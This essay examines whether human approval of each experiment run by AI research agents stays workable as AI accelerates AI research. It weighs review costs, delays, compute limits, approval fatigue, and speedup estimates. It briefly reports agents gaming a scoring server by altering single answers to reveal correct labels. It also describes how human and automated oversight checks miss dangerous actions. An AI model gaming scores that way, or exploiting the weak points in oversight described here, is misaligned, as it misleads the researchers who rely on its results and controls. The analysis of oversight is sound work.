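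The team scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. A score of 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Each agent worked in its own isolated sandbox, where it proposed ideas, wrote code and trained models. It sent its predictions to a server outside the sandbox, which returned a score. The agents shared their findings on a forum. Both models were small, so each training run took less than two hours.

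Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, running for a combined 800 hours. Compute and model use cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour.

At that rate, a two-hour run costs about $44 even if we count all the agent's time toward it. A reviewer would have to stop more than half of such runs to justify spending $25 on each review. If the agents had submitted one job every two hours, they would have needed 400 reviews, which would have cost $10,000, more than half as much as the research.

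Per-job approval would also have slowed the project. Each agent ran for about 89 hours, long enough for 44 two-hour runs in sequence. If a reviewer answered instantly but worked only from nine to five, an agent could start four runs a day, and the 44 runs would take 11 working days.

People helped most before the first job. When the team gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction, the agents improved faster and reached a higher score than when all nine started without one and soon converged on a few ideas. In preliminary tests, agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents with none, and committing to specific ideas in advance wasted compute that the agents would have redirected after the first bad signs. Approving a detailed plan for the whole project instead of each job could have the same drawback.

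The low price doesn't mean the results are useful. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but a second method worked only on mathematics. One of the top methods had recovered 78% of the gap, but when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect their setup was at fault and that the idea may still work. Anthropic also acknowledges that people chose the problem and created the scoring, which is a large part of the work in most research.

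The agents also cheated. One trick was to change their answer to a single test question and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Nobody on the team had foreseen these tricks, so a person approving each job might well have let them through. The later test on a production model showed that the method was of little use there. Such tests are expensive, so a size limit would still send them to a reviewer.

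### Whether a waiting job leaves chips idle

The price of an agent-hour also gives a first estimate of what delay costs. If an agent cost $22 an hour while it waited, a 20-minute wait would add about $7 to each review and raise the size limit from $250 to about $320. The 15-hour average wait for a reviewer who works office hours would add $330 and raise the limit to $3,550, almost the cost of a confirmation run. This estimate is probably too high, because a waiting agent uses little compute and the chips it would have used can run something else.

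OpenAI's figures from August 2026 support this. When the company restricted its Astra models, other models took over most of the freed chips. The reported percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says researchers also reported finding other uses for the compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the same figures measure the effect of a safety restriction, which moved the compute elsewhere and hardly reduced the total.

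An earlier restriction had a different effect. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training (containers are isolated environments for running software). Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, partly because OpenAI also paused this training on its latest models for two weeks. Researchers could respond to the August rules by switching to models the rules didn't cover, but the July shutdown affected a service that the training depended on.

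Per-job approval, like the July shutdown, applies to every job, so there is no unrestricted work to switch to. The chips stay busy only if reviewers have approved enough jobs in advance. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs 640,000 chip-hours of approved work to stay busy for the 64 hours between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. Ten large runs could supply that much work, but even thousands of quick tests could not.

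If there is enough approved work, a delay only changes the order in which jobs run. Suppose job A loses $100 of value for every day its result is late, and job B loses $60. If A waits a day for approval and B takes its place, the company loses $100 on A and gains $60 on B, a net loss of $40. If the chips sat idle instead, the company would lose the full $100, and every job behind A would also be late.

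Approval delays add up when an agent needs each result before it can choose the next job. A project of 30 such runs could finish weeks late even if other projects kept the chips busy in the meantime. The company would run as many experiments as before, but each line of research would take longer to reach an answer.

### Whether chips or labour limit AI research

How much this slower research matters depends on whether the company is short of compute or of labour, and economists and AI researchers haven't settled that question. Chips do seem scarce on the rental market. SemiAnalysis reports that the H100's contract price rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026 and that on-demand capacity had sold out. But a company that already has a large cluster might still benefit from more researchers or agents.

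In 2024, Forethought asked five researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much labour, and enough extra compute to run the copies. The researchers estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of jobs was already waiting for compute. Small experiments were an exception, because writing the code usually takes longer than running them. The sample was small and came from the interviewers' own networks, and the researchers had no experience at the time of anything like today's agents.

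They also disagreed about how much further the available compute would go with better choices. One thought allocating resources better would make a project 20% faster, another put the gain at 10 to 100 times, and a third said it didn't matter much. If the higher estimates are right, good approval decisions would be very valuable, but agents with good judgement could bring the same gain.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how readily companies replace one with the other when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra labour can make up for a lack of compute, for instance through more careful experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements,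 and extra labour achieves little without more compute.

Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu used this change to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But larger models may need larger experiments. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the best models a company could afford, the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

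Suppose that compute and labour start in balance and have equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's formula. Doubling labour without adding compute raises research output by 47% if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, but has no effect if it is zero. If faster approval lets agents do more work, it has the same effect as adding labour, so its value could be anywhere in that range.

The data are too weak to choose between the two elasticity estimates. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only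 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but the gap is large enough to make both elasticities doubtful.

Whitfill and Wu also co-authored the newer paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could also ask how much more progress they would make if every approval were instant.

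Labour and compute are also becoming harder to separate, because agents' work itself uses compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that growth continues, an agent waiting for approval will free a noticeable amount of compute for others.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the labour in AI research as a range of tasks that people or AI can do. The tasks are complements, so slow progress on one holds back the rest. The paper notes that a shortage of compute for experiments could also limit progress, but leaves this out of the model. Approving each job would be a task that only people can do, because the company's rule forbids AI to do it. In such a model, approval holds research back more and more as AI speeds up the other tasks,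 unless compute runs short first.

If compute limits a company's research, faster approval gains it little, because the cluster is already full. Stopping useless jobs becomes more valuable, since each one takes the place of a useful job. If that useful job would have been worth twice its rental cost, the size limit falls from $250 to $125. The company then has a purely financial reason to keep reviewers for its larger jobs, provided the reviewers choose better than the agents do.

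If labour is what limits research, some chips sit idle. A useless job then wastes very little, while waiting for approval delays work that could run immediately. The size limit for jobs that run without approval should therefore be much higher, and only the risk of harm justifies reviewing most jobs.

Both can be true within one company. If Forethought's interviewees are right, labour mostly limits small experiments and compute mostly limits large ones. If approval takes two hours, an agent waiting to run a six-minute test loses that time to protect 24 cents' worth of compute. The same wait matters less for a confirmation run, which would probably have to queue for its 64 chips anyway.

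## How well people judge requests when there are too many

A review costs $25 only if the reviewer spends five minutes on it. If the number of requests doubles and the company hires nobody, she can either let the queue grow or spend half as long on each request. Colleagues get annoyed as soon as the queue grows, because they and the agents are waiting for answers, but they rarely mind a hasty approval, since most jobs are harmless whether or not she reads the requests.

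### How approval turns into a formality

A reviewer who gets 240 requests in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. That is enough time to read the agent's description of a job and see how many chips it needs, but not to read the code. So she judges whether the description sounds reasonable, and language models are good at writing descriptions that do.

Refusing a request also takes longer than approving it. Suppose a reviewer can approve a request with one click but needs ten minutes to explain a refusal. With 240 requests a day, refusing one in ten would take four hours, half of her working day. So she refuses only the jobs that look clearly wrong, and the approval rate rises towards 100%. Someone looking for ways to speed up research then notices that reviewers approve almost everything, and argues that the company could drop the review without losing anything.

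Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects people to stop double-checking an agent's work after it holds up for the first few rounds, even if they have time to check it. He also estimates that they won't have time, because 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time researchers can read about 100 million words. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and approving each job doesn't require reading everything an agent writes. But reviewers who can't read the work itself depend on summaries, which an AI system will probably have written too.

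### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The best-documented case is Claude Code, which by default used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic put the share at 97% in August and interpreted this as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. For new sessions on most subscription plans, Anthropic then replaced the prompts with an automated check.

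About 62% of users had at some point bypassed Claude Code's permission prompts or turned them off for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Besides looking at the approval rate, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

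The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing to lose, so an engineer protecting her own team's data might do much better than 13.6%. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, unless the testers who got through 50 prompts had clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and differences between their tasks could explain part of that gap.

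People looked harder at bigger decisions. When Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. These rejections suggest that at least some users read the plans, but they don't prove that users would spot a dangerous one, since many surely just wanted something different.

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. It therefore advises against rules that require people to approve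 every action, because it expects them to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Users' interruptions suggest that people are still watching. But about half of them happened because Claude lacked some context, needed correcting, or was slow, stuck or doing too much. Those users were checking whether the work was going well, which isn't quite the same as checking whether it was dangerous. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

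### Code review under a target to double output

Code review is closer to job approval, because the reviewer gets finished work and has some time to look at it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that each engineer merged. The developers reached the goal in the tenth month.

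Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The table applies the study's percentages to a company that started with 100 pull requests a month.

| Pull requests per month | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
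| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | about 100 |

Together, the reviewers commented on two thirds more pull requests than before, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month, so they hadn't become lazy. But the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company gave much of the work to AI review bots, which covered about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end.

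The number of pull requests seems to be a better explanation than blind trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the missing reviews hadn't been catching much. But these measures miss many defects and any slow decline in maintainability, and He et al. claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

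At Anthropic, where code review is also a bottleneck, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website, and missed the rest. All of those bugs had survived whatever checks people made at the time, so software can evidently find some mistakes that human review misses. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would also have raised for people to read.

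Code reviewers report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. Among these, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. So overloaded reviewers don't necessarily give the riskiest work the most attention.

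### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied overloaded human reviewers for much longer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 1.2 million software reminders, such as notices that a patient was due for a vaccine, shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Ignoring a reminder is like approving a job, because each lets the person get on with other work.

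Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, so two extra reminders would roughly halve it. The rate was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. These associations across clinicians are large, but they don't come from an experiment.

Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder, and acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline as people got used to them. The harm seems to come from having to deal with several requests at once, especially repetitive ones. That is another reason to review near-identical jobs as one batch.

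People also defer to machines when they have plenty of time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. According to the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

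AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another mammography study, in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Readers also looked at those cases less.

A job request works like such an all-clear, because the agent has already judged the job worth running and explains why. The radiologists had more reason for doubt than a job reviewer would, since nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. But the test was artificial, with no patients at stake, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about job review on a research cluster.

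### How far this applies to experiments

None of these studies looked at people approving experiments. Permission prompts are a harsh comparison because they interrupt people's own work and each covers a single command. If each agent submits two jobs a day, OpenAI's October figures imply that the average researcher would get about five requests per working day, and she could probably consider each one properly. A central reviewer with 96 requests a day would reach the fiftieth early in the afternoon.

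If a job uses compute from her own team's share of the cluster, the person approving it has a reason to refuse that a user clicking through prompts doesn't have. For a large run, her decision is probably more like approving a plan, and Claude Code's users rejected plans fairly often.

Software is unusually easy to supervise. Anthropic points out that people can test, compare and review code before release, and expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A company can also undo a bad code change, but it can't recover the chip-hours used by a useless experiment. The finding that people give less thought to each request as requests multiply therefore probably applies to experiments, but it is much less safe to assume that quality would hold up as it did for software.

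### What a high approval rate proves

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and reviewers approve every harmless one. If agents submit 60,000 jobs a day, six are harmful. Each review costs $25, as before.

| Share of harmful jobs caught | Approval rate | Harmful jobs that run each day | Review cost per harmful job stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 6 | – |
| 5% | 99.9995% | 5.7 | $5 million |
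| 13.6% | 99.9986% | 5.2 | $1.8 million |
| 50% | 99.995% | 3 | $500,000 |
| 90% | 99.991% | 0.6 | $278,000 |

The approval rates in the first and last rows differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so nobody could use them to tell an excellent reviewer from one who approves everything unread. The excellent reviewer is worth her cost whenever a harmful job causes more than about $280,000 in damage, while a reviewer who approves everything unread is never worth the cost.

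Real reviewers also refuse harmless requests. Claude Code's users refused 3% of prompts, or 300 in 10,000, and in this example at most one of those 300 would be harmful. People would mostly be refusing because they wanted the agent to do something else. Neither a high nor a low approval rate would therefore prove whether reviewers catch dangerous jobs.

The refusal rate is much better evidence about ordinary waste than about rare disasters. A reviewer who refuses 3% of jobs can't prevent waste in more than 3% of them. At $25 per review, she breaks even only if the jobs cost at least $833 each, compared with $250 for a reviewer who stops 10% of jobs because they are useless. A high approval rate is therefore a good reason not to check small jobs for waste, but a poor reason to drop all checks for rare disasters.

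The planted commands strengthen Anthropic's case against permission prompts beyond the 97% figure, because they directly measured how often people catch danger. If job reviewers also caught only 13.6% of dangerous jobs, approval would prevent about a quarter as much harm as it would if they caught half.

Even so, careless approval can be good value if it is quick. A ten-second click costs about 83 cents, and if it caught 13.6% of harmful jobs, the company would pay about $61,000 for each one stopped, which is less than it would pay with the careful reviewer in the last row. But five harmful jobs would still run every day, while management might believe that somebody was checking them.

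A reviewer can't learn from experience which row of the table applies to her. With 96 requests a day, she would get a harmful one about every five months, and if she missed it, she might never hear about it. To find out which row applies, the company would have to plant harmless imitations of dangerous jobs among the real requests.

### Deterrence, accountability and records

Approval can prevent harm even if reviewers never refuse a request. A researcher who knows that a colleague will read her request may decide not to have her agent cut corners. Suppose 1 job in 10,000 is harmful when jobs need approval, and 1 in 2,000 would be harmful if they didn't. At 60,000 jobs a day, dropping approval would raise the daily number of harmful jobs from 6 to 30, even though reviewers had approved every request.

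It is less clear that approval deters agents, which have no careers to lose. If a company trains them on which requests people refuse, they may learn to submit fewer bad jobs, or only to describe bad jobs more persuasively. The deterrent probably weakens, at least for human researchers, once everyone knows that reviewers are approving requests without checking them.

A named approver also gives the company someone to ask when a job goes wrong. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making people feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. That seems plausible for a reviewer with time to form her own opinion, but a reviewer with 30 seconds per request is only nominally accountable, because she has no chance to understand the jobs she approves.

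The scheduler can log every job whether or not a person approves it. Requiring approval adds a record of who approved the job, what the agent told them and, most importantly, which jobs the reviewer refused and why. Refusals are useful for building the automated checks that might replace the reviewer. When Anthropic tested its check on real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it had only 52 examples, which came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check missed about nine of them (17%). Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action themselves.

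A company that stops requiring human approval of each job also stops collecting refusals. It could still collect some by having people properly review a random 1% of jobs. At 60,000 jobs a day, this would take about six full-time reviewers. They would see plenty of wasteful jobs, but if 1 job in 10,000 is harmful, they would see a harmful one only about every 17 days.

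## The research speedup at which approval of each job stops working

A company can review each job carefully as long as requests come slowly enough. As AI speeds up research, either the reviewers run out of time or the agents wait so long that the company loses much of the speedup. The supply of chips limits how many large jobs need review, because a cluster has room for only so many, however fast the agents are. Reviewers' time, agents' waiting time and the supply of chips each set a limit that is easy to calculate. In the calculations that follow, every number without a named source is an assumption.

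### When reviews fill the working day

A researcher without AI runs two jobs a day, and each takes five minutes to review. Approval therefore takes ten minutes a day, which few people would mind. If the number of jobs rises in step with the speed of research, approval takes an hour a day at 6× and the whole eight-hour working day at 48×.

The company would surely stop requiring approval of each job long before the speedup reached 48×. At 6×, reviewing takes an hour of each researcher's day, so a company with 800 researchers already needs the equivalent of 100 full-time reviewers. At 24×, it needs 400. An hour a day is an arbitrary threshold, but it is an eighth of the working time of highly paid researchers, and most managers would start to question whether the reviews are worth it.

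Whether approval of each job still works depends as much on the starting rate of jobs as on the speedup. In OpenAI's October figures, approvals took an average of about 27 minutes per working day, 2.7 times the ten minutes assumed here. The single agent in the duplicates project submitted 24 jobs per working day, which take two hours to review, so anyone supervising such a project would be past the one-hour mark even without any speedup.

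### Delay and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is the rule in computing that when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic applies it to organisations and gives its own code review as an example. The company also says that its staff, working with very capable models, now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue.

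Research goes in cycles, in which the result of one experiment suggests the next. If a cycle takes *w* hours of work and *d* hours of waiting for approval, and AI does the work *k* times as fast, then

overall speedup = (*w* + *d*) ÷ (*w* ÷ *k* + *d*)

A cycle with 24 hours of work and a 3-hour wait for approval takes 27 hours. Making the work 8 times as fast cuts the work to 3 hours but doesn't shorten the wait, so the cycle takes 6 hours and the overall speedup is only 4.5×. Even if the work took no time, the 3-hour wait would limit the speedup to 9×.

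The loss is small at first. Doubling the speed of the work gives an overall speedup of 1.8×, and quadrupling it gives 3×. But the company gains less from each further improvement in its agents, and making the work 16 times faster gives an overall speedup of only 6×.

These figures assume that researchers needed approval before the agents arrived. If they started jobs without it, the old cycle took 24 hours rather than 27. Doing the work 8 times as fast then gives an overall speedup of 4×, and the ceiling is 8×.

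The ceiling depends only on the ratio of work to waiting. A half-hour wait in a cycle with four hours of work also gives a ceiling of 9×. For a quick test with an hour of work and a 20-minute wait, the ceiling is 4×. Delay therefore limits small jobs first, because their cycles are short.

Approval slows research less when experiments take a long time to run. Suppose the experiment runs on the chips for 12 of the 24 hours, and agents can't shorten that part. If they do the other 12 hours of work 8 times as fast, the cycle takes 13.5 hours without approval and 16.5 hours with it. Approval makes this cycle 22% longer, compared with 100% in the first example.

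An agent can also work on something else while it waits. The ceiling then applies to each line of research, and the company as a whole loses less. Or a reviewer can approve three steps in advance, so three cycles require only one wait. This raises the ceiling from 9× to 25×, but she has to approve the later jobs without knowing the results of the earlier ones.

However, the wait is unlikely to stay at three hours. Waits grow steeply as reviewers get busier, so a company that approaches the limit on reviewer time will usually reach the limit on delay too.

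### Why approval of large jobs stays feasible

If each job uses 1% of a cluster for 24 hours, the cluster can start at most 100 jobs a day, however many agents request them. One reviewer spending five minutes on each job could approve them all in a little over eight hours. Seven reviewers splitting the jobs could spend half an hour on each within the same time.

The definition of a "large" job has to include its duration as well as its width. If jobs of the same width ran for only an hour, the cluster could start 2,400 a day, and reviewing each one for five minutes would take 25 full-time reviewers. A company with 800 researchers might still find that acceptable.

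Cost and delay are also minor for jobs this size. Using 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster for a day costs about $56,000 at the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 per chip-hour. Half an hour of a reviewer's time costs $150, or about 0.3% of that. A three-hour wait for approval adds 12.5% to the length of a 24-hour run and less than 2% to that of a week-long run.

If the company doubles its cluster but still reviews every job of 1,000 chips or more, it can have twice as many jobs to review. But that increase depends on how many chips the company buys rather than on how fast its agents are, and each review still costs a tiny fraction of what the job costs.

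The table shows how far each limit moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 1 minute | An hour a day at 30×, the whole day at 240× |
| Review time | 5 minutes | An hour a day at 6×, the whole day at 48× |
| Review time | 30 minutes | An hour a day at 1×, the whole day at 8× |
| Wait per cycle | 20 minutes | Overall speedup below 73× |
| Wait per cycle | 3 hours | Overall speedup below 9× |
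| Wait per cycle | 15 hours | Overall speedup below 2.6× |
| Job size | 0.01% of the cluster for 1 hour | At most 240,000 jobs a day |
| Job size | 1% of the cluster for 1 hour | At most 2,400 jobs a day |
| Job size | 1% of the cluster for 24 hours | At most 100 jobs a day |

When agents work around the clock and the reviewer keeps office hours, the average wait for approval is about fifteen hours. A company that wants to keep approving small jobs should therefore start by staffing nights and weekends. Cutting each review to a minute would also help a great deal, at least in theory.

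### Labour uplift, number of jobs and research speedup

The time reviewers need depends on the number of jobs, but published estimates mostly describe labour uplift (how much more work researchers produce with AI) or the pace at which AI models improve. Treating these three quantities as interchangeable can give a very wrong estimate of the speedup at which approval of each job stops working.

Even labour uplift has several meanings. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research prefers a measure he calls serial labour acceleration. This is the factor by which everyone at a company would have to speed up at everything, including meetings, for the company to be as well off without AI as it is now with it. Increasing the number of staff by the same factor would help much less, because a large team can't do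 a year of one person's thinking in a month.

A survey might instead ask how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This tends to give a higher number, because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they didn't advance research by four years.

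Research also needs compute for experiments, which AI labour doesn't supply. Greenblatt's rough formula is

research speedup = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where both inputs are multiples of what they were before. Four times the labour with the same compute makes research about 2.15 times as fast. He considers exponents for labour of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and these give 1.5× and 2.6×.

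The pace of AI progress rises even less, because models also improve through larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to more training compute. If algorithms improve faster but training compute grows at the same rate, a 2.15× research speedup raises the pace of AI progress to about 1.75×.

Greenblatt and others have also estimated how much labour uplift would double the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt's formula gives about 5.3×, and he understands that the model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8×. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview says it would take roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic had observed, which would be about 40× if that uplift was 4×. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this figure.

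Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress takes about 10× as much labour. She estimates that this requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4× to 9×. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the company needs still more labour to maintain the new pace.

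The number of jobs could follow any of these quantities, or none. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) quotes an Anthropic researcher who credits some promising directions to people being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". That could easily mean ten jobs for one useful result. In other teams, most of the extra labour may go into code and documents, and the number of jobs may hardly change.

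Whether approval works can depend on whether the number of jobs grows with research speed or with labour. In Greenblatt's model, research goes 2.5 times as fast when AI progress doubles. If jobs rise only as fast as research, approval takes 25 minutes a day. If they rise with labour, it takes 53 minutes on Greenblatt's figure, 100 minutes on Cotra's, and 6 hours and 40 minutes if the labour requirement really is 40×.

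### What happens to job size when compute is fixed

If the company's compute stays the same and its agents submit six times as many jobs, the average job must shrink to a sixth of its former size. Suppose the company runs 100 jobs that cost $1,500 each. A reviewer who stops one job in ten as useless saves $15,000, and at $25 per review her time costs $2,500. If the company instead splits the same $150,000 among 600 jobs of $250 each, stopping one in ten still saves $15,000, but the reviews also cost $15,000, so approval only breaks even.

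Agents can also shrink jobs by making the code run faster. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to speed it up. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speedups in real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was. But even a small part of that gain would let the same cluster run noticeably more jobs.

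Jobs can't keep shrinking, though, because some ideas only work in large models. One of Forethought's interviewees cited training with human feedback, which may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 but works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company that tested everything at small size would discard such ideas. So companies will probably run a huge number of tiny jobs alongside a few large ones, and the average job size won't describe either group well.

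Compute doesn't usually stay fixed, either. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, because labour and compute each limit how useful the other is. With four times as much of both, Greenblatt's formula gives four times the research speed, and the company can run four times as many jobs without making each one smaller. Each review then protects as much money as before, but the reviewer still has four times as many requests to read.

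### Present estimates of the speedup

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4×. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many may not have thought hard about the question and developers are known to overestimate such gains. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration was about 1.55×, or about 1.75× for research engineering alone, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees' estimates were closer to 1.5× than to 4×.

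METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR thought the results were weak evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and people are bad at calibrating such answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the model in question was very unlikely to fully automate research, but objected that Anthropic's argument ignored the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation. Per-job approval comes under pressure during that speedup, when people still run the research but receive far more requests to approve.

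In its survey, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked with AI and how much more value they produced. It still warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

Kwa (2026), writing in July, avoided that problem by starting from a measure of output, the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption about the code is a strong one, since AI can write many lines where a person would write few.

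The most thorough estimate so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3× or 3×. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed a 1.9× speedup (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

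This compares Anthropic with its own recent past. AI already helped somewhat before October 2025, so the speedup over having no AI may be a little higher.

Other ways of reading the same scores give lower numbers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the analysis, and fall to 1.4× when METR includes other companies' models. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4×, by treating Mythos, which came from a much larger training run, as a one-off jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main evidence. He may be right, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

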